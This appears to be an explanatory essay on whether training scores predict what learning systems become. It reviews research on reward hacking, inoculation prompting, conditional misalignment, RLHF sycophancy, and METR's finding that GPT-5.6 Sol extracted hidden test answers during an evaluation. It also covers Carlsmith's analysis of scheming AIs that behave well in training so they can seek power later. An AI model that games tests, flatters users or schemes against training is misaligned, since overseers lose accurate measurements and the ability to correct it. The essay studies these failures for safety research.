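The fully trained transformers behaved roughly as if they had memorised the tasks when trained on up to 128 of them. Those trained on 362 or more behaved like ridge regression, and those trained on 182 or 256 ended somewhere in between. Transformers trained on 16 to 128 tasks first came to resemble ridge regression, so their loss on new tasks fell. They then specialised in the training tasks, and that loss rose again.

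The formula predicts such a detour when the general method is slightly less accurate but simpler. Carroll and colleagues therefore estimated λ for the finished transformers. For the memorising solution, λ rose with the number of tasks and overtook the value for ridge regression at about the point where the detours began. They hadn't expected it to stop rising above 32 tasks, as it did. This may mean that the transformers had memorised the tasks only partly.

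The formula describes Bayesian inference, so Carroll and colleagues treated it as a qualitative guide to SGD. It predicts that the transformers will always switch from ridge regression to memorisation eventually, but those trained on enough tasks never did. They may have lacked capacity or training time, or SGD may differ from Bayesian inference here. The trade-off also doesn't account for "grokking", in which a network first memorises its training data and later switches to a simpler rule with the same loss. Training can therefore move in either direction between solutions with similar losses, and the result may depend on when the developers stop it.

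### The coin at the end of the level

In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed how training can produce competent but unwanted behaviour when two strategies earn the same reward. They trained agents to play CoinRun, a platform game, and rewarded them for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so going to the coin and going to the end were rewarded equally. When the researchers later moved the coin, the agents often ignored it and went to the end, avoiding obstacles as skilfully as before.

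The agents ignored the coin less often when the researchers placed it at random in a small share of the training levels, because the two rules then earned different rewards. Developers can break a tie this way only if they know which rules to separate and can create a situation where those rules earn different rewards. Turner's alternative criterion would start to differ only in a future year, so nobody can collect feedback from that year now, though developers could show an AI a false date.

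### Learning to cheat from honest answers

Turner also suggested that a model might learn to cheat even if training rewarded only honest answers, and he mentored the project that tested this. In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini programming problems, each with several test cases, one of which was wrong. A program could pass the wrong test only by treating that input as a special case, which the researchers counted as a hack. When a system prompt (an instruction placed before the problem) told the model to pass the tests even if this required special cases, it hacked 28% of the time.

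The researchers sampled ten answers to each problem and kept only honest ones. They checked these with an AI judge and inspected many by hand, which left 146 examples. They trained one copy of the model with the original prompt and another with the encouragement to hack removed from the prompt. On new problems of the same kind, the first copy hacked less than before and the second hacked more, although every final answer in its training data was honest.

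The probable cause is the reasoning the model wrote before each answer. Half of the reasoning passages mentioned the test cases, 32% contained a stated intention to pass them, and 20% contained a remark that one was wrong. Training taught the model to think about passing tests without being told to, because the prompt no longer included that instruction. The researchers' labels were tied because they recorded only whether the final answer was honest, but the training loss also depended on the reasoning, which the model learned to reproduce.

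The effect also depended on the starting model. After training on the same answers without the encouragement, GPT-4o hacked more than before. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had high rates of hacking to begin with, hacked less. But every model hacked more after this training than after training with the original prompt.

Turner saw the result as support for his view that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. A commenter on the post distinguished two versions of this claim. The first is that training on a line of written reasoning makes that reasoning more common, which fits the experiment well. The second, that training on an output strengthens the internal computation that produced it, is less certain, because the gradient favours whatever change most easily makes the output more likely, and that change could strengthen a different computation. Training on the answers without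 the reasoning would help to separate the two claims, and the researchers agreed that it would be informative.

The researchers had seen the effect only in this programming task and a multiple-choice version of it, and they thought it was almost certainly not the reason that leading models cheat. Their follow-up, *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, reversed the procedure. They generated answers under prompts that discouraged misbehaviour, then trained the model on those answers as if the prompts had allowed misbehaviour. This reduced several kinds of misbehaviour, including flattery and special-case code. However, in the discussion under *Recontextualization mitigates specification gaming*, they acknowledged that one reinforcement learning run had earned less reward with the method than without it, including on the measure of what they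 wanted.

### Inoculation prompting

Developers can also change what a model learns from bad examples by asking for the bad behaviour in the training prompt and leaving the request out when they use the model. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on correct answers to school mathematics problems, written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then used Spanish and capitals when it answered unrelated questions too. They next added "You always speak in Spanish" to the prompts and trained on the same answers. When tested without that instruction, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. When the added instruction asked for capitals instead, the model kept the Spanish and almost never used capitals.

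In another experiment, half of the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. After training, the model answered new questions in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. When the researchers added the Spanish instruction to only the Spanish examples, the model reliably answered in French.

The instruction to answer in Spanish is part of the network's input, so it changes the training loss, and the solutions are not exactly tied. But a Spanish answer to a request for Spanish is also little evidence of which language to use when nobody has asked for one. Always speaking Spanish and speaking it only on request therefore fit the examples about equally well, and the model's earlier behaviour favours the second.

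Tan and colleagues proposed that the instruction makes the behaviour less surprising, which reduces the pressure to change the model as a whole. Suppose a model chooses between Spanish and English and gives Spanish a probability of p. Under the standard loss, a Spanish example pushes the model's preference towards Spanish with a strength of 1 − p. If the instruction raises p from 0.01 to 0.95, the push falls from 0.99 to 0.05.

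They tested the idea by first teaching a model that "Alice" writes in capitals and "Bob" in Spanish. Prompts that relied on one of these associations worked as inoculation only after the model had learned it. In a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found that instructions that drew out more of the unwanted behaviour before training usually prevented more of it afterwards, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four comparisons. In a fifth case, the starting model did not follow the instructions at all, so its behaviour before training could not be used to predict which of them would work.

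Inoculation can be sensitive to wording. In one experiment by Wichers and colleagues, the training data taught a model to agree with users about mathematics. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced this tendency, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made the instruction much less effective. Preliminary experiments also suggested that the effect of inoculation may weaken as training continues.

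*Countdown-Code* (2026) extended the test to reinforcement learning. Two Qwen models had to solve arithmetic puzzles but could also tamper with the program that checked their answers. With an instruction that pointed to the loophole, they exploited it in nearly every attempt during training. When the researchers removed the instruction, the cheating almost disappeared. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that a different method, training on synthetic documents, did not protect models against emergent misalignment from reward hacking. Emergent misalignment means that training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in unrelated areas.

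A model trained with an added instruction may behave well without it but still behave badly when something in the prompt resembles its training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. All 90 questions requested the same unusual answer format. When the researchers asked for the model's name in that format, it claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time. They then repeated the training with an inoculation prompt, "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine of ten runs, this stopped the model from claiming to be Hitler when there was no system prompt. But the models made the claim almost every time when given the instruction again, and some also made it when told never to adopt unexpected characters. After training with a different inoculation prompt,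 the models made the claim only under prompts very close to the one used in training.

In ordinary reinforcement learning a model learns from its own answers, which may reduce the problem. Dubiński and colleagues tested this by training GPT-4.1 on false answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that asked for false answers. When later prompts repeated that instruction, the model gave misaligned answers to 11.6% of unrelated questions if it had trained on its own false answers, and to 21.6% if they had come from another model. Training on its own answers also removed the misalignment under prompts that only resembled the instruction.

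Diluting bad examples with good ones did not reliably remove the behaviour either. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% helpful conversation. On standard test questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned. When a system prompt requested answers to the same questions in the form of code, 22.3% were misaligned. A model that had lost the behaviour completely would have scored about the same on the standard test, so only the test with the coding prompt could distinguish the two models.

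## When a high score does predict the outcome

Sometimes we can predict what a process will produce from the scores and a little general knowledge. In the 500-bit example, we only need to know that there is always a single flip that improves the score and that the process keeps improvements. The strongest argument for predicting outcomes from scores is that many real processes resemble this one. If improvements are available almost everywhere, the route a process takes has little effect on its final score.

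### Low training loss in large networks

Large neural networks fit this description surprisingly well. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) points out that SGD reliably lowers their training loss, even though a deep network's loss has a vast number of points where the gradient is zero. Someone who pictures the loss as a hilly landscape over two parameters would expect training to get stuck in a poor valley, as the three-bit process gets stuck at 100.

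But a point with zero gradient is a local minimum only if no direction leads downhill. Suppose the loss near some point is

L = 5x² − y²

If training could change only x, the point x = 0 would be a minimum. When training can also change y, the same point is a saddle point, where the loss rises in one direction and falls in another. If every direction were equally likely to curve up or down, a quarter of the points with zero gradient would be minima in a model with two parameters, but only about one in 10^30 would be minima in a model with a hundred.

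Real curvatures in different directions are not independent of one another. Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, reviewed mathematical results on random surfaces with many dimensions. On these surfaces, zero-gradient points with a high loss almost always have downhill directions, and the share of directions that lead downhill is larger at points with a higher loss. Most local minima have a loss close to the lowest possible. They then located zero-gradient points in small networks trained on shrunken images, and found the same relationship between the loss and the share of downhill directions.

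Saddle points can still slow training. In the example above, gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 multiplies y by 1.2 at every step. If y starts at 0.001, it takes 38 steps to reach 1, and its growth over the first 20 steps lowers the loss by less than 0.002. Training can therefore seem to have reached a minimum when it is slowly leaving a saddle point. Momentum and the noise in SGD help it leave.

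Having far more parameters than training examples also helps. Du, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks*, proved that gradient descent from a random start reaches zero training loss if the network is wide enough. The weights of such a network hardly move during training, so the way its outputs respond to a gradient step hardly changes either. For a single training example,

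new error ≈ (1 − ηH) × old error

Here η is the step size and H measures how sensitive the output is to the weights. If η is 0.1 and H is 2, each step multiplies the error by 0.8, and 50 steps reduce it from 1 to about 0.00001. With many examples, H becomes a table of numbers, and the proof shows that every combination of errors keeps shrinking.

However, the proof requires a width that grows as the fourth power of the number of examples. For 1,000 examples this is a trillion units per layer, before allowing for the network's depth, so the theorem does not cover the networks that developers use. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, warn that nobody has verified that practical networks meet the assumptions behind the comparison with random surfaces. *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (2026) cites a proof that a few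 extra units can turn bad minima into saddle points, but notes that other traps remain. The evidence that large networks reach a low training loss is stronger than the evidence for any one explanation of why they do.

It is also easier to predict that training will reach a low loss than to predict which network it will produce. A huge number of parameter settings have a low loss, including some that have only memorised random labels, and training needs to reach just one of them. A wide network can even memorise a fixed list of parity strings without learning the parity rule. We can therefore be confident that M(s) will be high after training while knowing very little about s.

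### Lizards on four islands

Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages arrive at similar forms, is evidence that scores can also predict the form of a solution. One well-measured case is the *Anolis* lizards, or anoles, of Cuba, Hispaniola, Jamaica and Puerto Rico. *Patterns, Mechanisms and Genetics of Speciation in Reptiles and Amphibians* lists six types of anole, including trunk-ground and twig anoles, each with its own habitat and build. Most of these types evolved separately on each of the four islands.

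Mahler, Ingram and colleagues (2013), in *Exceptional Convergence on the Macroevolutionary Landscape in Island Lizard Radiations*, tested whether these similarities went beyond chance. They measured features such as limb length, head length and the number of toepad scales, and found each species' closest match on another island. On average, these matches were much closer than in simulations of what chance would produce. The researchers also used the lizards' family tree to estimate which fitness peaks the lineages had moved towards, and found that separate lineages had moved to the same peak far more often than chance would predict. Jonathan Losos, one of the researchers, described the tests in Anole Annals' *Replaying The Tape Of Life* (2013).

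The researchers inferred these peaks from the lizards' bodies and ancestry rather than by measuring fitness, so the second test partly assumes that similar forms reflect similar selection. The resemblance itself is well supported. Feiner, Jackson and colleagues (2020), in *Plasticity and evolutionary convergence in the locomotor skeleton*, measured the skeletons of 95 species and found that the types had diverged in similar ways on different islands. *A new, fast method to search for morphological convergence with shape data* reports significant convergence in five of the six types, with trunk anoles as the exception.

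Someone who expected the other islands to have the same types of anole as Cuba would mostly be right. But Jamaica has no grass-bush anoles, and neither Jamaica nor Puerto Rico has trunk anoles. Cuba also has snail-eating anoles that look like chameleons and have no counterpart elsewhere. Mahler and colleagues concluded that land area affects whether lineages reach new peaks, which may partly explain why the two smaller islands lack some types.

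The lineages also had similar starting points, since they were all anoles. In a comment on Losos's post, Kevin de Queiroz noted that the amount of repetition to expect depends on where evolution starts. The woodpecker and the aye-aye started with very different bodies and evolved different tools for getting the same food. The anoles are therefore good evidence that habitat can determine which of the forms available to a lineage evolve, but weaker evidence that anyone could predict those forms from the habitat alone.

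### Shortcuts that the designers had not foreseen

A process can also find high-scoring solutions that its designers never thought of. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects examples from digital evolution, in which a computer copies candidates with random changes and breeds from the successful ones. In one example from the early 1990s, Karl Sims tried to evolve simulated creatures that could move across land, scoring them by their average speed over ten seconds. The creatures evolved to be tall and rigid and to fall over rather than walk or crawl, and some somersaulted to travel farther.

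Selection may be able to reach this solution in small steps, because each small increase in height raises the score, whereas part of a leg may not help at all. When a pole topples about its base, its middle moves sideways by half the pole's height. A pole 2 metres tall therefore averages 0.1 metres per second over ten seconds, and one 2.2 metres tall averages 0.11.

Another exploit needed only one program to find it by chance. Researchers were evolving repairs for faulty software and scored each candidate by comparing its output with the correct output, which they kept in text files. Perfect scores suddenly appeared, although the programs were clearly still broken. One candidate had deleted the files, and without them the test gave every candidate full marks.

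We cannot estimate from these stories how often such shortcuts turn up. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for surprising results and chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions. If an experiment contained a loophole that no candidate exploited, the researchers would have had no story about it to submit.

Current AI systems find shortcuts too. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the task's hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same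 agent software.

When METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, it estimated a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. When it discarded those attempts, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. When it counted them as successes, the estimate was over 270 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement of the model's abilities.

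The size of the gap shows that the model found shortcuts on tasks that strongly affected its score. METR reported the cheating it detected, not the loopholes the model overlooked, so its results do not show that a model will find every shortcut that would raise its score. The model also cheated during an evaluation, so these runs do not show which shortcuts its training had rewarded. METR believes that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats.

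### Traits that already vary

Turner's short cut, which lets a forecaster ignore the mechanism behind a trait that already varies, works only if the process can detect the differences. The Price equation makes the conditions for this exact. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law*, writes it in a form equivalent to

change in the average of z = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

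Here z is the trait, w is a candidate's number of offspring divided by the average number, and Δz is the difference between the offspring's trait and the parent's. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive if candidates with more of the trait leave more offspring. The last term is the average of wΔz over the parents.

Suppose half the wolves in a population run at 50 kilometres an hour and half at 60, and the slow ones leave one pup each while the fast ones leave three. Then w is 0.5 for slow wolves and 1.5 for fast ones, and the covariance is 2.5. If pups run as fast as their parents, the last term is zero, and the average speed rises from 55 to 57.5. We can predict this without knowing anything about muscles or genes. For rifles, z is zero for every wolf, so the covariance is also zero.

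The trait must also be heritable, as with the breeder's mice. If the fast wolves were fast only because they had eaten better, the pups of both groups might average 55, and the last term would then be −2.5 and cancel the covariance.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, applied similar reasoning to language models that agree with a user's false belief. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, developers train a reward model to predict their preferences, and the language model then trains to earn a high reward. For a small amount of optimisation,

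change in the rate of agreement ≈ β × p(1 − p) × d

Here p is the model's initial rate of agreement, d is the average extra reward for agreeing, and β is the strength of optimisation. With β = 0.1 and d = 1, the rate rises by 2.5 percentage points if it starts at 50%, by only 0.1 points if it starts at 1%, and not at all if it starts at 0%.

To test the prediction, Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken view to factual questions. For each resulting prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers grew, the one they kept agreed with the user more often on the prompts where agreement had scored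 higher, and less often on the others.

The measured rewards were therefore enough to predict the direction of change, without any study of the network's internals. This test selected among finished answers and did not retrain the model, but Shapira and colleagues also found that a model was more sycophantic after RLHF than before it.

Average rewards can mislead when selection is strong. Suppose half of a model's answers agree with the user and half correct the user's mistake. Every correction gets a reward of 1. One in a hundred of the agreeing answers gets 10, and the rest get 0. Agreeing answers average only 0.1, and keeping the higher-scoring of two answers cuts their share from 50% to about 25%. But keeping the highest-scoring of 500 raises their share to 92%, because a group that large usually contains at least one answer that scores 10.

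### Traits that the process cannot observe

In Turner's dog-sitter example, suppose that 10 of 100 candidates would steal if left alone in the house, and that one of the ten also steals during the interview. Rejecting that candidate reduces the share of thieves among the remaining candidates from 10% to 9.1%. If nine of the ten stole during the interview, rejecting them would reduce it to 1.1%. How much the share falls depends on how closely candidates' behaviour in the interview matches their behaviour when alone in the house.

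Once all the remaining candidates behave well in interviews, more interviews of the same kind would not help distinguish between them. Similarly, SGD stops correcting misbehaviour outside training once the training examples contain nothing correlated with it.

Selection based on a test can even favour candidates that behave differently when tested. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which Charles Ofria tried to stop digital organisms from evolving to replicate faster. His system measured each mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment and removed the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates in the main population eventually rose anyway, because the test always used the same inputs and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when given those inputs.

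Ofria then varied the inputs, but some organisms evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up their replication, so they often passed the test. He finally succeeded by tracking replication rates along each lineage and removing any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

### Checking a selection argument

A selection argument is strong when the candidates vary widely, many small improvements lead to the predicted solution, the signal reflects those improvements, the process has enough time, and few other solutions score equally well. A prediction can come true when not all of these conditions hold, as it did for the program that deleted its target files, but then it depends more on luck or on some other knowledge of the process.

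| Condition | Wolves will evolve rifles | RLHF will make a model agree more often with mistaken users |
|---|---|---|
| Rich variation | Fails: no wolf has any part of a rifle | Holds if the model sometimes agrees and sometimes corrects the user |
| Small improving steps | Fails: a barrel without a trigger is no use | Holds: training can make agreement slightly more likely at each step |
| A signal that registers them | Holds only for a working rifle | Holds on the prompts where agreement earns more |
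| Enough time | Fails: waiting does not create a path | Probably holds, since RLHF increased agreement in the model tested |
| Few equal rivals | Holds: no other wolf would hunt as well | Holds for the rate of agreement, but not for the reason behind it |

For the language model, the argument supports predicting that it will agree with users more often on prompts where the reward model favours agreement. But a model might agree because it has learned to please the user, or because it has learned the same misconception as the people who compared the answers. Both kinds of model could earn the same reward on those prompts, so predicting what a model would do elsewhere requires testing it on prompts where the two kinds would answer differently.

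## Does selecting for reward produce a system that seeks reward?

A model might also agree with mistaken users because it expects a reward for agreeing. Researchers call an AI that chooses its actions to get reward a reward-seeker. It would score well in almost any training environment, and many people have inferred from this that reinforcement learning will produce reward-seekers once AI systems are capable enough. This matters for safety because a reward-seeker does the task only to get the reward. If it could get the reward by altering the computer that records rewards, it would have no reason to do the task.

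In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner rejected the inference that selecting for reward produces a system that seeks it. He called a system a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. This definition is based on the system's choices, so a system can meet it without explicitly representing reward. Turner was writing about model-free policy gradient methods, which don't build a model of the world for planning, but he expected similar conclusions to hold for many systems that do plan.

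### Reward as reinforcement

Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press triggers an update that makes the robot's recent actions more likely in similar situations. Turner argued that the update strengthens whatever computations led to those actions, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. It strengthens thoughts about reward only if they helped produce the actions, and a robot that doesn't know about the button has no such thoughts.

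A policy with two weights, a and b, shows the difference. Let t be how strongly the robot's network registers rubbish, and r how strongly it registers that acting would bring a reward. The robot acts with probability

p = 1/(1 + e^(−(at + br)))

After a rewarded action, the policy gradient raises a in proportion to t and b in proportion to r. Suppose both weights start at zero. If t is 1 and r is 0 throughout training, b stays at zero however large the rewards are. When the robot later finds the button, with no rubbish in sight, t is 0 and r is 1. It presses the button 50% of the time, which means training has given it no preference. If r had been 0.5 during training, b would have grown half as fast as a. By the time a reached 4, b would be 2, and the robot would press the button 88% of the time.

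Turner accepted that training selects for high reward. But training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, as the CoinRun agents showed.

Some reinforcement learning methods are proven to converge to the policy with the most reward, but the proofs assume that the method takes every state and action into account, and a real agent that tried every action would soon kill itself. One such method, value iteration, keeps an estimate of the future reward available from each state and repeatedly updates it from the estimates for neighbouring states. Suppose a drug that gives a reward of 1,000 is twenty steps away, staying at home gives a reward of 1 per step, and each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 10%. Travelling to the drug is worth about 122 and staying at home is worth 10, so value iteration converges to travelling. Turner remarked that if such theorems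 applied to people, their own learning would force them to become drug addicts.

He also thought that an agent with other goals would avoid becoming a reward-seeker. A robot that already cares about clearing rubbish, and understands how training works, can foresee that pressing the button would teach it to press the button again. It would then clear less rubbish, so it has a reason to leave the button alone.

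### Lower loss as a reason to expect a model

One commenter agreed that gradient descent does not find optimal policies and that trained policies probably don't purely optimise anything. But the commenter argued that if model A has a lower loss than model B, that is a strong prima facie reason to expect training to produce A. In the commenter's view, the mere possibility of obstacles does not remove this reason, so anyone who expects training not to produce A should say what specific obstacle would prevent it.

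On this view, reward-seeking should have the lower loss because rewards rarely match the intended task perfectly. Suppose an AI's graders make mistakes on 5 tasks out of 100, and reward a wrong answer on each of those. An AI that does every task correctly earns 95 rewards, while one that gives whatever answer it correctly predicts the graders will reward earns 100. Graders' mistakes turn up in ordinary training, so the AI can benefit from them without discovering a rare sequence of actions.

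However, a model that had simply learned the graders' misconceptions would earn those five rewards too. Reward-seeking has a clearer advantage when the mistakes are varied and the model can predict them from general knowledge of how people grade, because the model then needs one rule rather than many exceptions.

The commenter also asked why Turner was not surprised that GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, had learned to think about the meanings of words. Its training started from random parameters, so at first it had no thoughts about meaning for gradient descent to reinforce. Nobody could have said in advance how training would produce such thoughts, but there was still good reason to expect them because they lower the loss.

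Turner replied that GPT-3 learned by supervised training, which gives an exact gradient towards the correct next word, whereas reinforcement learning provides feedback only on what the system did. He added that a network learning to get through mazes has to distinguish exits from walls, so training favours features that do this, but the network does not have to represent the computer register that triggers its updates. This is a good answer for the maze but less convincing for tasks in which knowing about the graders earns extra reward.

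In a later essay, Turner withdrew one of his original arguments. He had argued that reward-seeking would have to appear early in training to become a system's main goal, and that the system would not yet have learned about reward by then. But a language model is trained on text about reward, and about AIs that pursue it, before its reinforcement learning begins. In the two-weight example, r would then start above zero. Turner now accepts that training could reinforce thoughts about reward, though he still doesn't expect reward to become the main goal.

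### The raspberry and the blueberry

Turner's reply in the comments included an example of an agent that affects its own training. The agent received a reward of 1 for each raspberry it obtained, and it now cares about raspberries. A new task offers a reward of 100 for a blueberry at the end of a maze. The agent foresees that if it got the blueberry, training would make it seek blueberries and it would then get fewer raspberries, so it never enters the maze. As with the StarCraft glitch, the reward has no effect on training because the agent never receives it, but here the agent avoids the reward deliberately.

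Another commenter called this a bizarre combination of abilities. They argued that an agent that can predict how a reward would change it can also predict the reward, and that any sensible agent with such a model would go for the blueberry unless it had some other reason not to. The commenter offered to bet that EfficientZero, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment and plans with it, would take the blueberry, but did not report running the test.

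A third participant answered that predicting a reward is different from choosing by it. Suppose the agent expects to collect one berry a day for 100 days. If it stays out of the maze, it will collect 100 raspberries and get a total reward of 100. If it enters, it will collect blueberries instead and get a total reward of 10,000. An agent that ranks plans by predicted reward enters the maze, and one that ranks them by predicted raspberries stays out. Both agents can have the same accurate model of the world.

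EfficientZero ranks plans by predicted reward because its designers built it that way. The blueberry example shows that an agent with other goals could avoid becoming a reward-seeker, but it assumes that training has already produced such an agent.

A different objection is that a model-free method, which does no planning itself, can still produce a policy that responds intelligently to reward. Suppose a game has two levers, one of which pays 1 and the other nothing. If a simple network without memory learns to press the left lever and the payoffs are then swapped, it keeps pressing left. But if a network with memory also receives a record of its past rewards and trains through many such swaps, it learns to change levers after a few failures, perhaps five, and can then do so with no further change to its weights. In this game, though, getting the reward is the whole task, so the result does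 not show what the network would choose if getting the reward and doing the task required different actions.

### Human goals and genetic fitness

Turner used evolution as a counterexample to the general inference. Natural selection favours genes that increase inclusive genetic fitness, which counts the gene copies an organism passes on through its own offspring and the relatives it helps. Yet it did not produce people who pursue inclusive genetic fitness itself. Nate Soares, who posts as So8res, defended this claim about people in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022). He asked readers whether they would resist giving up something they enjoy because they would have fewer descendants without it, or simply because they enjoy it. He also asked whether parents fundamentally care that their children have genomes.

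Some people think humans are closer to pursuing fitness than this suggests. The commenter who defended the argument from lower loss thought people have a fairly strong desire for fit grandchildren, which further selection would strengthen. *Have we really forsaken natural selection* judges humanity by results and concludes that it is plausibly doing "staggeringly well" by natural selection's standards. *A lot of people want kids*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that most people seem to care about children but finds this little reason for optimism about AI. It argues that if AIs cared about kindness only as humans care about genetic fitness, they would eventually find their own equivalents of birth control, which would satisfy their version of kindness without resembling anything people wanted.

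In a post with the alternative title *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties*, Kaj Sotala disputes the premise that evolution selected humans for fitness. He imagines a breeder selecting moths for light colour. Each copy of the gene variant for lightness leaves 45 copies in the next generation, while each copy of the variant for darkness leaves 32.5. These numbers are the variants' fitnesses, and they measure how strongly the breeder favours lightness. But it would be odd to say the breeder is selecting for fitness, because the aim is light moths.

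The traits that natural selection favours can change or even reverse. Bacteria that make a toxin and its antidote can kill their rivals, but once every survivor has the antidote, making the toxin wastes energy. After the toxin disappears, making the antidote is wasteful too, and once the bacteria have lost both, the toxin is useful again. Sotala argued that selection favoured desires for sex, for children and for looking after them, and that people still have all three. Foragers had smaller families than farmers long before modern contraception, so today's small families may be an old response to circumstances rather than a break with what evolution favoured.

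A critic replied that selection in wild moths favours whichever colour helps them survive and reproduce, so lightness and darkness are not arbitrary targets. On this view, survival and reproduction describe what selection favours better than any colour does. Another commenter noted that animals moving between climates have always been under selection for "long fur if cold, otherwise short fur", as well as for fitness. Both descriptions fit the same history, so we cannot tell from it which one selection was "really" for.

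In response, Sotala agreed that when circumstances change, a learned goal may stop serving the purpose for which training or evolution favoured it, but he rejected the claim that evolution gives a strong reason to expect an AI's behaviour to become unrecognisable. His critic thought such a mismatch was already enough to cause serious trouble, because abstract drives can suddenly lead to new behaviour. For example, people have always feared death and cared about others, but these motives led them to eradicate smallpox only recently.

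*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) objects to the whole comparison between evolution and AI training. Pope mainly disputes the prediction that AI capabilities will leap ahead suddenly, as human capabilities did, but part of his argument concerns goals. Evolution changes the genes that set up a brain, and the brain then learns from its own reward signals and predictions, which are not defined in terms of genetic fitness. If a brain updates twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a twenty-year generation, while evolution makes one. On Pope's account, a modern person is a fresh training run in new surroundings, so the difference between modern and ancestral behaviour does not show a trained system misbehaving after deployment. Developers usually train an AI's network directly, rather than setting up a separate learning process as evolution does.

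If Pope is right, the human case is poor evidence about how often reinforcement learning will produce reward-seekers. It still supports Turner's point, because one counterexample is enough to show that selecting for something does not always produce a system that pursues it. However, a capable AI that understands its training has the concept of reward, which makes reward-seeking more likely than fitness-seeking was in humans. For most of their evolutionary history, humans had no concept of inclusive genetic fitness, as Joe Carlsmith points out in his report *Scheming AIs* (2023).

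### Finished models and the path to them

Carlsmith's main subject is the schemer, an AI that behaves well in training in order to gain power later for its own ends. A schemer can earn as much reward as a reward-seeker, so he considers what else might determine which one training produces. One approach is to compare the finished models and ask which one training favours. The other is to follow training step by step and ask which model it reaches first. Carlsmith notes that the path may not matter if SGD always reaches the model it favours.

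If we compare finished models, schemers might be simpler than reward-seekers, because almost any sufficiently ambitious long-term goal gives an AI a reason to behave well in training. But a schemer also has to work out whether to behave well or defect, which takes computation that a reward-seeker can use for the task. Carlsmith distinguishes two ways such properties could matter. A simpler goal might free some parameters for earning more reward, in which case we only need to know which model earns the most. Or SGD might be biased towards simple models even when they earn no more reward, in which case we need to know how strong that bias is.

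Carlsmith considers a model whose training rewards it for collecting gold coins within an episode, a stretch of activity that shares one reward. By the time the model understands that it is in training, it may have learned to value all round gold objects, which would earn it slightly less reward than it could get. Training might correct this by teaching it to value only gold coins within the episode, or it might teach the model to value gold coins over all time. In the second case, the model would have a reason to earn full reward now, so that developers would leave its goal unchanged and it could collect more coins later. Many goals lead to this kind of scheming, so one of them may be close to the goal the model already has.

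If caring about coins for an extra day earns no more reward than caring about them for one episode, the gradient doesn't favour the extra day, and SGD cannot jump straight from a goal that covers one episode to one that covers all time. Carlsmith regards this as a relatively strong objection to accounts in which training creates a long-term goal because that goal leads to more reward. He doesn't think it rules them out, since SGD may find a gradual route in a network with very many parameters. The objection also doesn't apply if the model acquires a long-term goal for another reason and starts scheming once it understands its situation.

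### Counting schemers

According to the counting argument, we should expect training to produce a schemer, because more possible schemers than non-schemers get high rewards. A model that simply does the task needs a fairly specific goal, and so does a reward-seeker, whereas a schemer could have any of a vast number of long-term goals. This reasoning does not account for the path training takes to reach a model.

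Carlsmith gives some weight to a loose version of this argument but doubts the strict version, which treats every high-scoring model as equally likely. He compares it to guessing where Bob went for dinner. If Bob's area has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, and he picks a restaurant at random, there is a 91% chance he ate Chinese food. But if Bob prefers Mexican food, the number of Chinese restaurants hardly matters. Similarly, SGD may favour or disfavour schemers as a class.

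Gradient descent may easily overcome even an enormous numerical advantage for schemer-like goals. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ such goals for every other goal, and each step of gradient descent can at least halve the set of goals that remain. Then 100 steps are enough to offset the imbalance, and Carlsmith understands that training a very large model may take more than a million. He made up the 2¹⁰⁰ figure, and the steps would offset the imbalance only if something in training selected against schemers. He concludes more loosely that scheming is a possibility to take seriously because many different goals lead to it, but this doesn't establish how likely it is.

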